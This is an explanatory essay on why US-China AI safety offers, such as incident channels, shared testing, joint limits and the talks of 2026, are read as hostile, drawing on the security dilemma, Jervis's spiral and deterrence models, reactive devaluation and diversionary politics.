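# Why conciliatory AI safety overtures can be read as hostile moves

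## What is an AI safety overture, and what threat could a rival see in it?

On August 30, 2026, the social media account Yuyuan Tantian attacked the American AI company Anthropic in a post. The account is affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, and Chinese officials often use it to signal their thinking. The United States and China were preparing their first official talks on AI in more than two years, and the post set out terms for the talks. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the post described the "control" that Americans proposed for AI as an attempt to make China accept an order that American companies had helped to write.

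An overture is an offer or gesture meant to open cooperation with a rival. In an AI safety overture, the sender presents the offer as a way to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, such as accidents, loss of human control, or misuse by criminals and terrorists. The sender may or may not mean it, and the receiver usually has to respond before finding out. Six forms matter most in AI:

- Talks between officials. The two governments held an AI dialogue in May 2024 and then nothing until Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start again, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls remarkable. (Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing.)
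- Incident channels, through which one government can quickly warn the other that an AI system has failed or done something dangerous. Both governments announced such a channel in September 2026, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) recounts.
- Shared testing, where each side compares its methods for finding out what a model can do before release. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said in November that he expected an exchange of this kind, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
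- Disclosure of test results or of things that went wrong. There is plenty of room for it: Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites a count by the research group Concordia AI in which only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with any release over the past year.
- Joint limits on development, meaning an agreement not to build past some point, or not until certain safeguards exist. The calls for slowing down that Thorbecke describes came from companies, not governments. OpenAI's chief scientist, for one, wanted voluntary slowdowns until developers shared a safety standard.
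- Unilateral restraint, where one side holds back without waiting for the other. Trump showed little appetite for this in September 2026, saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

These overtures would require very different things of the country receiving them. An incident channel needs a phone line and some staff. A joint limit could make a country lose its place in what both governments regard as the most important technology of the age, and the loss may be permanent if the other side cheats. The complaint in the August post extended even to the talks themselves, which suggests that modest offers can arouse suspicion too.

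China also makes overtures. In July 2026 it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and committed by its founding agreement to making AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan among the 29 founding members. In this case the United States receives the overture, and American officials have had their own suspicions.

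### How one side's safety becomes the other side's danger

Two states can frighten each other even if neither wants a fight. When one takes steps to protect itself, the other cannot be sure those steps are only protective, so it takes steps of its own, which the first then sees as evidence of a threat. Scholars of international politics call this the security dilemma, a term coined by the political theorist John Herz. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, draws on Herz to argue that if the two countries gave up all cooperation on AI out of fear, neither would be safer.

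Anthropic's model Mythos shows that withholding an AI model for safety can look hostile even when there is little ill will behind it. Mythos is very good at finding security flaws in software. This prompted a round of repairs in the United States, and Bessent's department worked with the eleven largest banks to patch their systems, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. But the same ability can be used to break into systems. Chinese officials told Bloomberg's sources they feared that Americans could turn such models on China, and they asked why Anthropic would not let China use them for ordinary purposes. Keeping a dangerous tool from a rival looks prudent in Washington, but to Beijing it means that the other side has a tool China cannot use even to find flaws in its own software.

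Export controls, which are legal limits on selling technology abroad, have had a longer run of the same trouble. Washington blocked the Dutch firm ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines in 2019, banned exports of high-end Nvidia AI chips in October 2022, and widened the machine restrictions a year later. Asia Times (2026) describes what Chinese firms did next. They bought second-hand machines and smuggled chips, trained models in Southeast Asian data centers, and turned to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In July 2026 Bessent said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones, and he floated sanctions. So the controls produced workarounds, and the workarounds became grounds for more controls. (The policy has not moved in one direction only. During the May summit Reuters reported that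 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's second most powerful chip.)

The security dilemma only partly fits this history. In its pure form, both sides want only to be safe, but neither can prove it. American officials say openly that they also want to stay ahead, so a Chinese official who concludes that the controls are meant to hold China back is not making the kind of mistake the theory describes.

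### Four hostile readings

A receiver who distrusts an AI safety offer can take it for a trap, a probe, a confession of weakness or a political weapon.

Suppose one country is a year ahead in AI and the other is catching up. If both stop, the second gives up its chance to close the gap. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, expects Washington to use the talks to write global rules that lock other countries into permanent disadvantage, while conceding nothing on chips. Anthropic's own publications have added to the suspicion. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) summarizes a paper in which the company sketched two futures and favored the one where the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules. Reaching that future would require tighter chip controls on China. In June, Anthropic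 also said that slowing AI development would likely be a good thing. The two positions are compatible, since a country with a comfortable lead has room to slow down for safety's sake. But in Beijing, together they look like a plan to get ahead and then keep others from catching up.

A limit on AI development can disadvantage either the leader or the follower, depending on its design. A freeze keeps the follower behind, while a ceiling on model capability lets it catch up, because the leader reaches the ceiling first and has to wait there. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails is understandable given this risk, since he feared that restraint would make the United States lose its lead. Both governments can therefore see the same negotiation as a threat, and either can be right, depending on the terms.

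Proposals for shared testing and talks among experts are the easiest to suspect of being a probe. To compare tests, each side has to reveal some of what its models can do, where they fail and how its researchers find out. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that a dialogue with China would likely involve theft of intellectual property. He cited no Chinese plan to do this, but the dispute over distillation makes his prediction easy to believe. Chinese officials have a similar worry about American software. According to Yuyuan Tantian, China's industry ministry had warned that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code could send users' location and identity data to remote servers without their consent. Chinese officials would already have that worry when considering an American proposal to inspect Chinese systems.

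A rival may also assume that nobody offers restraint from a position of strength. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in talks to Washington's fear of losing the race. *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, found American "panic" quite understandable given how good Chinese models had become. Two months earlier, Bessent had said the two countries were going to discuss guardrails because the Chinese were "substantially behind us," according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026). Lawder reports that Bessent also said there would probably be no discussions if China were leading. Each side took willingness to talk as proof that the other was losing. They could not both have been right, and both may have been wrong, since a government might want talks simply because it fears the technology. The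 practical danger is that a receiver who thinks the sender is desperate will hold out for more.

A rival can see an overture as both a trap and a sign of weakness, even though a country that is losing might seem to have no lead to lock in. The *Global Times* commentary argues that Washington has given up hope of knocking China out and now wants to stretch its remaining window of advantage as long as possible. On this account, Washington is making the offer because its lead is shrinking.

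The last reading is that the overture is aimed at people other than the rival. An offer that a rival refuses can make the rival look reckless, and an offer to third countries can draw them to the sender's side. Xiao reports that some in American policy circles saw China's new organization as a response to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI and its supply chains. *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that by August the State Department was drafting a letter warning 35 governments that they could not belong to both. Kazakhstan already did, as The Jerusalem Post (2026) noted. The reported parts of the draft don't call the Chinese body a weapon, but the department probably believes that membership shifts power. The audience can also be domestic. Chen thought that Trump's approach to China was a maneuver for the November midterm elections, and that containment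 would resume after the vote.

### Why the sender cannot simply explain itself

A misunderstood sender might try to clear things up by stating its intentions, but such a statement proves little if it is just as easy to make insincerely. Game theorists call this cheap talk. In July 2026 Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, and in November Bessent spoke of keeping human judgment firmly in command of it. Both may have been sincere, but a government that was secretly racing ahead without safeguards would have said the same. Cheap talk is useful when two sides already want the same thing, such as to agree on whom to call in an emergency. To judge whether the sender is trying to gain an edge, the receiver will look for a costly signal, an act that only a sincere sender would find worth the sacrifice.

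Such evidence is scarce for AI. Satellites can count missile silos and photograph data centers, but a photograph can't show what the chips are training or what the finished model is for. The same model can be used to patch software or to attack it. Capabilities also change faster than governments negotiate, so an accurate picture may be out of date within months. Xiao adds that much of the best knowledge about advanced AI is in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to make policy. A government can therefore make a sincere promise about AI without knowing whether its own companies are keeping it. Companies also make their own proposals, and foreign readers have to decide whether these represent the state's position. Yuyuan Tantian's post barely distinguished Anthropic from the US government.

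Accidents add to the confusion. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao worries that a malfunctioning AI system could pass for a coordinated attack and act so fast that officials would have little time to tell the difference. Diplomats address this kind of problem with confidence-building measures, which are limited steps, such as hotlines, advance notifications and inspections, that reduce fear and miscalculation without requiring either side to disarm. The United States and the Soviet Union set up several at the height of their rivalry. Xiao suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, and the channel announced in September follows the same idea. It requires far less trust than a joint limit would, but it still requires some, because an official who is told that a rogue AI agent was an accident has only the caller's word.

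### Mistaken, opportunistic or right

When a government denounces a safety offer as hostile, there are three broad explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The receiver may be honestly mistaken. American officials said in May 2026 that they wanted to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. If that was all they wanted, the August post was wrong about their aims, and better evidence of those aims should in time have softened the charge. Chinese leaders would also probably say much the same in private as in public, because they would believe the charge.

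Or the receiver may know that the overture is not hostile but gain from calling it hostile. The post appeared less than four weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington. It demanded that the United States first prove that its companies obeyed the same safety, disclosure and audit rules that it wanted for others. That is a useful opening position whether or not anyone in Beijing felt threatened, and a leadership can also gain at home by presenting the country as surrounded. Reassurance does little good in this case because the receiver already knows that the overture is not hostile. Signs of this are a calmer tone in private, and accusations that rise and fall with the political calendar while the offers stay the same.

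The receiver may also be right to see a threat. Lawder reports that Bessent said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules for AI and "then roll those out to the world." Yuyuan Tantian's complaint about an American order is an unfriendly paraphrase of that statement. Only a different offer would help in this case, not better information or a quieter press. A good test of an overture is whether the sender will accept a version of its own proposal that reduces its advantage.

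A receiver can, however, be right about the effect of an offer and wrong about its purpose. A pause proposed purely out of fear of an accident would still keep the leading side ahead. Motives can also be mixed. Bessent said in one interview that he wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists and that he wanted America to stay ahead. In most real cases all three explanations will apply to some degree, and their relative weight may differ between the leader, the negotiators and the state broadcaster.

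## How does distrust turn a friendly gesture into evidence of hostility?

A government can see malice in a rival where there is none, or miss malice that is there, and either mistake can lead to war. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) connects each mistake with a model of how conflicts grow.

The spiral model, which Jervis also calls the World War I model, starts with two states that mainly want to be safe and could settle their differences. As in any security dilemma, one arms as a precaution and the other arms in response. The first state's leaders assume the rival knew why they armed, so they conclude it must be planning something, and they build more. After a few rounds, each side has plenty of evidence against the other, but much of that evidence is the other side's reactions to its own behavior.

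The deterrence model, which he links to World War II, starts with a state that wants things it can get only at others' expense. States content with the status quo underestimate its ambition and propose a compromise. The aggressor takes the compromise as a sign of weakness and keeps pushing, until it demands something the others will fight for.

The two models imply opposite policies. If the spiral model fits, a government should use threats sparingly and keep making offers even after the first is refused. If the deterrence model fits, those offers encourage aggression, and the government should show strength first. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, explains that if China and Russia were greedy states, this second approach would require Washington to seek greater military advantages, signal its resolve clearly, and adopt economic and political policies to weaken both. If China were acting mainly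 out of fear, the same policies would give it good reason to be afraid.

A country that receives an offer to limit AI has to judge the sender's motives. The sender may be a frightened government trying to make both sides safer, or an ambitious one trying to slow its rival down. Jervis argues that people who recommend conciliation and people who recommend firmness mostly disagree about which kind of state they are facing, rather than about which theory is correct.

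### Why the two are hard to tell apart

Rising hostility occurs in both models, so it can't settle the question. The United States and Japan took increasingly harsh measures against each other through the 1930s, ending with the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jervis thinks this escalation mostly revealed an existing conflict and wasn't a spiral, though it looks like one. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominating China, and the United States would rather fight than let Japan succeed. Historians disagree in the same way about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet held that nobody wanted it and that France and England magnified a trivial dispute while trying to resolve it. Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America had been at stake from the start.

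Governments have sometimes tried to learn a rival's intentions by asking. British leaders often discussed asking Hitler what he wanted, and the Americans asked Stalin soon after World War II. Jervis remarks that if a professor had suggested this, people would have called it proof that scholars are out of touch. Intercepting a rival's private messages might work better. A historian of the Eastern crisis of the 1870s thought that even the most anti-Russian members of Disraeli's cabinet would have calmed down if they could have read the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But if the czar had known they were reading his telegrams, he could have written them to reassure the cabinet.

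Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell whether the security dilemma caused a conflict. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls his shock on realizing that Jervis, a leading theorist of the security dilemma, had written an article arguing that it did not cause the Cold War. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis says that he gave different answers to that question over the years. A minister with a week to answer a proposal is in a much worse position to judge.

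Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. One reason is that leaders find their own good intentions obvious. As American troops approached the Yalu, the river on China's border with Korea, in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger of China intervening to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders could explain it only by unremitting hostility. Richard Perle, a Senate aide who later became an assistant secretary of defense, made a similar mistake when he argued that an American arms buildup would be needed if the Soviets were aggressive and would only waste money if they weren't. He overlooked the possibility that a peaceful Soviet Union would become frightened and arm in response.

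Threats also attract more attention than restraint. New weapons and occupied territory make news, but when the Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Finland after World War II, few people in Washington drew conclusions from it. Restraint in AI is especially hard to notice, because a decision not to train a model leaves no visible evidence.

Sometimes the two governments disagree about whether a statement was friendly. In 1973 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Nixon that the situation in the Middle East was unacceptable. Jervis suggests that Brezhnev may have thought he was honoring an agreement to consult when peace was in danger. The Americans heard a threat, and when war broke out that fall they felt that Moscow had not warned them. An official who receives a call about a dangerous AI system could similarly mistake a warning for blackmail.

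Pressure and power may make suspicion worse. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Joshua Kertzer argue that people turn to the deterrence model by instinct, while careful thought tends to lead them toward diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment under time pressure and a large analysis of texts by American foreign policy officials during the Cold War. *The Damocles Delusion*, which draws on experiments in the United States and China, finds that feeling powerful makes people rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs, and so see more threats. This could harm relations between the two countries, since each expects AI to make it stronger.

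Since the uncertainty won't go away, Jervis recommends policies that don't fail disastrously if they rest on the wrong model. These policies combine firmness with promises and attention to the other side's interests. He admits that neither governments nor academics have fully worked out how to do this.

### Three ways into a spiral

In *Three Types of Spirals*, a teaching note for an MIT course, Stephen Van Evera complains that Jervis's classic work on misperception never spelled out what spirals consist of. He distinguishes three kinds by what the state that starts the spiral knows and believes.

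In a security dilemma spiral, a state knows that its defenses threaten others and will probably provoke them, but it sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera calls this a tragedy and prefers to reserve the name "spiral model" for conflicts fueled by misperception. Better information would do little to help in a tragedy like this; the circumstances have to change. According to Jervis (1978), it would help if defense were easier than attack and if defensive preparations looked different from offensive ones. AI that can both patch software and break into it makes the second condition hard to meet.

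A state can also start a spiral by threatening others on purpose because it believes threats make them give way. When the other side gets angrier, the first state decides it hasn't threatened hard enough. Van Evera's examples include Kaiser Wilhelm II and the American general Curtis LeMay. The cure is to learn that states resist pressure more often than they submit to it.

A state may injure another's interests without noticing, because it doesn't know what they are, and then mistake the angry response for unprovoked aggression. Van Evera cites the American advance to the Yalu as one case. He blames some of these blunders on flattering national histories, which leave governments unaware of the grievances their past conduct created. He recommends more honest history and closer study of how the other side sees things.

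Export controls on AI chips could start any of these spirals, depending on what American officials believe. Some may know that the controls alarm Beijing but see no safer course. Others may expect pressure to make China give in, or may not see why anyone would feel threatened. An AI safety offer that explains American intentions could help only if the officials had not realized they were causing alarm. If they had caused it knowingly, Beijing already understands the policy well enough, and the offer would have to change the policy.

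Van Evera also notes that the spiral and deterrence models can overlap. A state may bully another because it thinks the other is cowardly, an impression that may come from earlier concessions. Such a spiral tends to be slow or to stop, because the bully knows it is bullying and a firm response shows that the other state is not cowardly.

### How an offer can raise suspicion without any mistake in logic

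Suppose a government sees an 80 percent chance that a rival is hostile, meaning that it wants to exploit the government, and a 20 percent chance that it is benign. The rival then proposes joint limits on AI. How much should the government change its mind?

How much a friendly offer should reassure a government depends on how often hostile and benign rivals would each make one. Suppose the government is 80 percent sure that its rival is hostile, and thinks that hostile rivals make such offers 50 percent of the time and benign rivals 60 percent. Out of 100 such rivals, 80 would be hostile, and 40 of those would make the offer. Of the 20 benign rivals, 12 would make it. So 40 of the 52 offers would come from hostile rivals, and a government that receives one should still be about 77 percent sure that its rival is hostile. The offer barely reduces its suspicion because hostile rivals are nearly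 as likely as benign ones to make it.

A second government also starts out 80 percent sure that its rival is hostile, but it thinks that hostile rivals make such offers 70 percent of the time and benign ones only 50 percent. Out of 100 rivals, 56 hostile ones and 10 benign ones would then make an offer, so the government should become about 85 percent sure that its rival is hostile. It has correctly applied the same rule as the first government, Bayes' theorem. Its assumptions are also defensible, because a hostile state has an extra reason to make soothing offers if it wants others to drop their guard, while a benign one may keep quiet for fear of looking weak.

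Repeating the offer will eventually win over the first government, but it will also make the second more alarmed. If each offer counts as fresh evidence of the same strength, eight offers lower the first government's estimate of the probability that the sender is hostile to about 48 percent and raise the second's to 98 percent.

| Government | Hostile rivals that offer | Benign rivals that offer | Sure of hostility after one offer | After eight offers | After no offer when one could have come |
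|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 60% | 77% | 48% | 83% |
| Second | 70% | 50% | 85% | 98% | 71% |

If an offer makes a government more suspicious, the absence of an offer must make it less suspicious. The last column shows that the second government's suspicion should fall slightly, to about 71 percent, when the rival makes no offer. A government that grows more suspicious whether or not the rival makes an offer is reasoning badly, whatever numbers it started with.

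An argument with the second government should therefore focus on the 70 and the 50, though a leadership that benefits from hostility may not want to have that argument. Unfortunately, the numbers can be self-fulfilling. If benign states learn that offers only arouse suspicion, they stop making them, and a larger share of the remaining offers then comes from hostile states. Using formal models of spirals, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that misunderstandings about what the other side believes can lead to conflict and drive its course.

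### John Foster Dulles and the shrinking Soviet army

The best-known study of a leader who seemed unmoved by good news is about John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959. In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) examined how a leader's overall view of the world shapes his picture of a particular country. He gathered Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union from 434 documents, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress, and broke them into 3,584 assertions. He rated each assertion on one of four scales, according to whether Dulles described Soviet policy as friendly or hostile, or the country as strong or weak, succeeding or failing, or generally good or bad.

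When Dulles thought Soviet policy had become less hostile, his general opinion of the Soviets hardly changed, which suggests that he was learning little about their character from their behavior. Instead, he tended to think that Moscow was weaker or that its policies were failing. He took good behavior as a sign that the Soviets were in difficulty, so it gave him no reason to think better of them.

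Dulles's reaction to the Soviet troop cuts fits that pattern. The Soviets announced a cut of 640,000 men in August 1955 and another of 1.2 million in May 1956. Dulles attributed the cuts to economic weakness and suggested that the men would go to work on more powerful weapons. When a reporter asked whether he would rather the Soviets kept the men in uniform, he said he would rather have them standing guard than making atomic bombs. Jervis cites this view as an example of a common bias, in which leaders see threatening motives in acts that a disinterested observer would call at least partly cooperative.

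The economic explanation was fairly reasonable. If the Soviet Union would have needed the workers whether it was hostile or benign, the cuts were about equally likely in either case, and someone who was 80 percent sure of Soviet hostility should have stayed at 80 percent. The remark about atomic bombs is harder to defend. If a smaller Soviet army was alarming, the larger one should have been comforting, but American officials had spent years citing its size as a reason for NATO.

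The example of Dulles has limits. He was speaking in public, with an alliance to hold together, and Jervis warns that it is hard to separate what a statesman believes from what he wants others to think he believes. At least one scholar has questioned whether Dulles's beliefs had much to do with what the United States did. According to Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, he and President Eisenhower did change their view of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but only in 1956, three years after Stalin's death. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* treats such slowness as normal, since a basic finding of cognitive psychology is that people's images of others change slowly and survive contrary evidence.

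### The same proposal from a different author

Ordinary people discount an enemy's proposals too, not just lifelong anticommunist officials like Dulles. In the 1980s the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues stopped pedestrians in California and described the same plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons to each of them. They told some that it came from President Reagan, some that it came from neutral analysts, and some that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Of those told it was Reagan's, 90 percent thought the plan favored the United States or treated both sides evenly, compared with 80 percent of those told it was the analysts' and 44 percent of those told it was Gorbachev's.

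Psychologists call this reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Some of the drop makes sense, because Gorbachev knew more about Soviet weapons than a Californian pedestrian did, and his support for the plan was some evidence that it would suit Moscow. But a plan can suit both sides, and many respondents seem to have assumed that what was good for him was bad for them. A later experiment by Ifat Maoz, Ross and others used a real peace plan written by the Israeli government. Jewish Israelis rated their own government's plan lower when they believed that the Palestinians had written it.

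Officials usually discuss a foreign offer in a group. In three large experiments, Kertzer and three colleagues found that groups were just as prone to reactive devaluation as individuals. Having a leader made little difference, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. In a related experiment on judging an adversary's resolve, groups started with higher estimates than individuals and then changed them less when new information arrived. A cabinet or politburo may therefore stick with the reaction of whoever spoke first.

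### What Chinese and American citizens make of each other

These experiments provide little evidence about China, where mistrust of American offers matters most for AI. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China, using data from 2016. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026) reports that they gave respondents two conflict scenarios, one in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii. Both Americans and Chinese said their own side acted defensively and the other side offensively. The pattern was stronger in China, where respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese intentions.

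The researchers also asked some respondents to consider the other side's perspective before answering, as diplomats often advise. This increased Americans' support for answering a conciliatory step with another, but Chinese respondents saw the step as weakness and became more inclined to escalate. When they imagined the American perspective, they gave it the intentions they already attributed to Americans.

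This difference between the two cultures may not be fixed. American opinion of China soured after 2016, and the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024. Abbe thinks Americans might now respond more as the Chinese respondents did. Opinion has since recovered somewhat, and 27 percent of Americans viewed China favorably in 2026, up from 14 percent in 2023. Other research she reviews suggests that imagining a rival's point of view builds trust when people expect to cooperate but makes them more defensive when they expect to compete.

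In later surveys, conducted in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, Mark Bell and Quek reminded respondents of things that theorists expect to calm the security dilemma, such as trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these reminders easily reduced the sense of threat, according to the summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page.

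Kertzer has also compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that scholars exaggerate the difference between them. That is a reason to take the surveys seriously, even though the public doesn't negotiate AI agreements and a diplomat with years of experience dealing with the other side may know better. The surveys still can't show how Xi Jinping or Donald Trump would respond to a particular offer.

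People may also fail to understand someone else's fear simply because they don't share it. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) asked some Americans why climate change or illegal immigration seemed dangerous to them, and asked others to guess what worried people would say. The participants weren't adversaries and nobody was trying to deceive anyone, but the guessers did better than chance only if they too thought the issue was dangerous. Starting with the worried people's emotions didn't significantly help, and sharing their politics mattered less than sharing their sense of danger.

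This suggests that a government that doesn't fear losing control of advanced AI will be bad at guessing why another government does. When the fearful government proposes a limit, the other may look for a motive it finds easier to believe, such as a wish to stay ahead.

### When suspicion is earned

Suspicion can be justified, because some offers are deceptive and a receiver who has met one should remember it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a large secret program to make them. An American official who learned of this had good reason to raise their estimate of how often hostile states make peaceful offers, from the first government's 50 percent toward the second's 70.

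Suspicious people are sometimes right. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official in the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could in order to overturn the existing order. Most of Britain's military officials disagreed. Vansittart explained that he knew the Germans better, but Jervis doubts that he had more evidence or reasoned better than they did. A correct suspicion doesn't prove that the habit of mind behind it is a good one, because the same habit applied to every rival would fail to recognize rivals who are acting out of fear.

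In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes describe offensive realists as holding that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even two benign states end up in conflict. Their opponents reply that a benign state should always be able to find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be believed but is still safe enough to risk. If the opponents are right, the security dilemma should be milder, and cooperation easier, than offensive realists expect.

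Even when suspicion is well founded, it can be unclear whom to suspect. Jervis asks whether a reputation for resolve belongs to a leader, a regime or a country, and how fast it fades, and finds neither good theory nor solid evidence on these questions. The same questions apply to a reputation for deceit. If it belongs to the country, a sincere new leader inherits the distrust that earlier leaders earned, and may have to concede a great deal before anyone notices the change, as Gorbachev did. If it belongs to the leader, a rival can safely judge a successor afresh. The question hardly arises for American officials judging China while Xi stays in power, but Chinese officials have to ask it about the United States every four years.

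A government can also accept an offer from a rival it distrusts. Jervis (1978) notes that states cooperate more readily when being cheated would do them little harm. If a government is 85 percent sure that its rival is hostile, the odds of hostility are 5.6 to 1, so an agreement is worth accepting if the gain if the rival is benign is more than 5.6 times the damage if it is hostile. An emergency phone line about AI accidents could easily meet that standard, because a hostile caller can do little with it except lie. A joint limit on AI development would almost certainly fail to meet it if nobody could check compliance.

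## When does a leader gain at home by treating an offer as a threat?

Leaders want to stay in power, so they may reject an offer that would benefit their country. An emergency phone line, for example, can be worth having even with a hostile rival. But a leader who has told the public for years that foreigners are surrounding the country may do better personally by denouncing the offer than by accepting it.

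Political scientists usually approach this question through the theory of diversionary conflict, in which a leader starts or keeps up hostility abroad to gain support at home. It might work because people who face a common enemy tend to feel closer to each other and to their leader, whose approval rises in a "rally round the flag" effect. Peace Science Digest explains that a quarrel with a friendly state would only add to the pressure at home, so the theory predicts that the leader will choose a target the public already dislikes. China and the United States each fit that description fairly well for the other.

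A leader who expects to lose office anyway has another reason to pick a fight. Suppose a president has a 10 percent chance of staying in office through the year, but would stay if he won a confrontation abroad. If he has a 30 percent chance of winning, the confrontation triples his chance of staying in office, even though his country will probably lose. Scholars call this gambling for resurrection.

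Leaders who count on a conflict to rally public support are often disappointed. In *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, Seo and Horiuchi (2022) used 34,118 survey responses from 27 countries to measure how 46 militarized disputes affected leaders' approval, and found that approval fell on average. The American war with Iran in 2026 fits this result. Cassier (2026) reports in *The myth of rally round the flag* that nearly three months in, 90 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of independents disapproved of President Trump's handling of the war. But 73 percent of Republicans were supportive, which may be enough for a leader who mainly worries about his own party.

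It is also unclear whether authoritarian leaders are more prone to diversion than democratic ones. In *The Dividends of Diversion*, Kisangani and Pickering (2009) studied military interventions by 140 countries between 1950 and 1996 and concluded that mature democracies were more likely than non-democracies to use force as a diversion, and more likely to benefit. Other researchers have found the opposite, or no difference. In *The Limits of Diversion*, Taylor Fravel (2010), a political scientist at MIT, examined two textbook examples that the theory should explain easily, Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands and Turkey's of Cyprus, and found surprisingly little support for it in either.

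### Refusing to end a quarrel

A leader who rejects an AI safety offer prolongs an existing quarrel, which is much less risky than starting a war. Fravel (2023) points out in *The myth of Chinese diversionary war* that a leader looking for a popular war has trouble finding a suitable opponent. China could easily beat the Philippines over a disputed reef, but the Chinese public would expect that and be unimpressed. A war over Taiwan would matter much more to the public, but China might lose it. Rejecting an American proposal avoids this problem, because the United States is powerful enough to impress the public as an opponent and there is no battle to lose.

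Drawing on research on eastern Ukraine, Konstantin Sonin of the University of Chicago argues that leaders also divert attention by escalating existing conflicts, which brings many of the same political benefits without the risks of a new war. The evidence against diversionary war is therefore weaker evidence against diversionary refusal, though it doesn't support diversionary refusal either.

Suppose a leader knows that an offer to cooperate on AI safety is sincere, and cooperating would bring him 3 units of political benefit. If he accepted publicly, he would have to drop the encirclement narrative, his claim that foreign powers are surrounding the country and holding it down. He would lose 5 units by dropping it, leaving him 2 worse off than if he refused. If he cooperated privately, he could keep most of the narrative and lose only 1, leaving him 2 better off. He therefore does best by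 denouncing the offer publicly and accepting it privately.

More reassurance wouldn't persuade him to accept publicly, but a more generous offer would if it raised his gain above 5. If he would lose the full 5 from a leak, he should refuse even the private deal once he thinks a leak is more likely than not.

Leaders find it hard to drop the narrative of a foreign threat because it lets them blame shortages on foreigners and treat critics as foreign agents. A leader who gives it up may also suffer politically simply for having reversed a public position.

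Some kinds of AI cooperation are easier to hide than others. Two officials can exchange phone numbers, or warn each other about a dangerous model, without telling many people. A joint limit on development would involve companies and probably inspectors, and it would be hard to keep all of them quiet.

### Quarrels in public, diplomacy in private

The best evidence that Chinese leaders behave like the one in this example comes from the political scientist Erin Baggott Carter's research, which appears in Brookings' *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy*. She thinks Chinese leaders most fear other members of the elite. Machiavelli advised princes to protect themselves from conspirators by being popular, because anyone who overthrew a popular ruler would face an angry public. Carter argues that Chinese leaders follow this advice by picking quarrels with the United States, because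 these quarrels appeal to a nationalist public. Her argument gets some support from Jessica Chen Weiss, who drew on five surveys and found Chinese attitudes more hawkish than dovish.

To test the idea, Carter needed to know when the elite was unhappy and the public wasn't. She used falls in the Shanghai stock index, which hurt the elite but spared most other people. In the 1990s the government rewarded loyal supporters with senior jobs at state companies that were about to list on the exchange, and these jobs let them buy shares cheaply before the listing. But only 9 percent of Chinese households invested in the exchange in 2011, and the index had no relationship with growth, inflation or unemployment.

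Carter then used some 10,000 pages of historical material to build a daily record of over 3,000 interactions between China and the United States from 1990 to 2010. When the index fell by 5 to 15 percent, the Chinese government was twice as likely to start a dispute with the United States. Falls of that size happened in about three months a year. She estimates that diversion may account for as much as 40 percent of the conflict China started with the United States.

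China quadrupled its diplomacy with Washington in the month after these episodes, nearly all of it in private. In the first half of 2010, for example, the index lost a third of its value. Chinese officials gave American visitors a lengthy presentation on their rights in the South China Sea, and Chinese media called relations strained. The editor of *Global Times* told the American ambassador, Jon Huntsman, not to worry, because the belligerence was necessary to satisfy the Chinese people. Huntsman predicted that China would "stomp around and carry a small stick." In July the market steadied, and Beijing restored military exchanges and accepted an invitation for President Hu Jintao to visit Washington.

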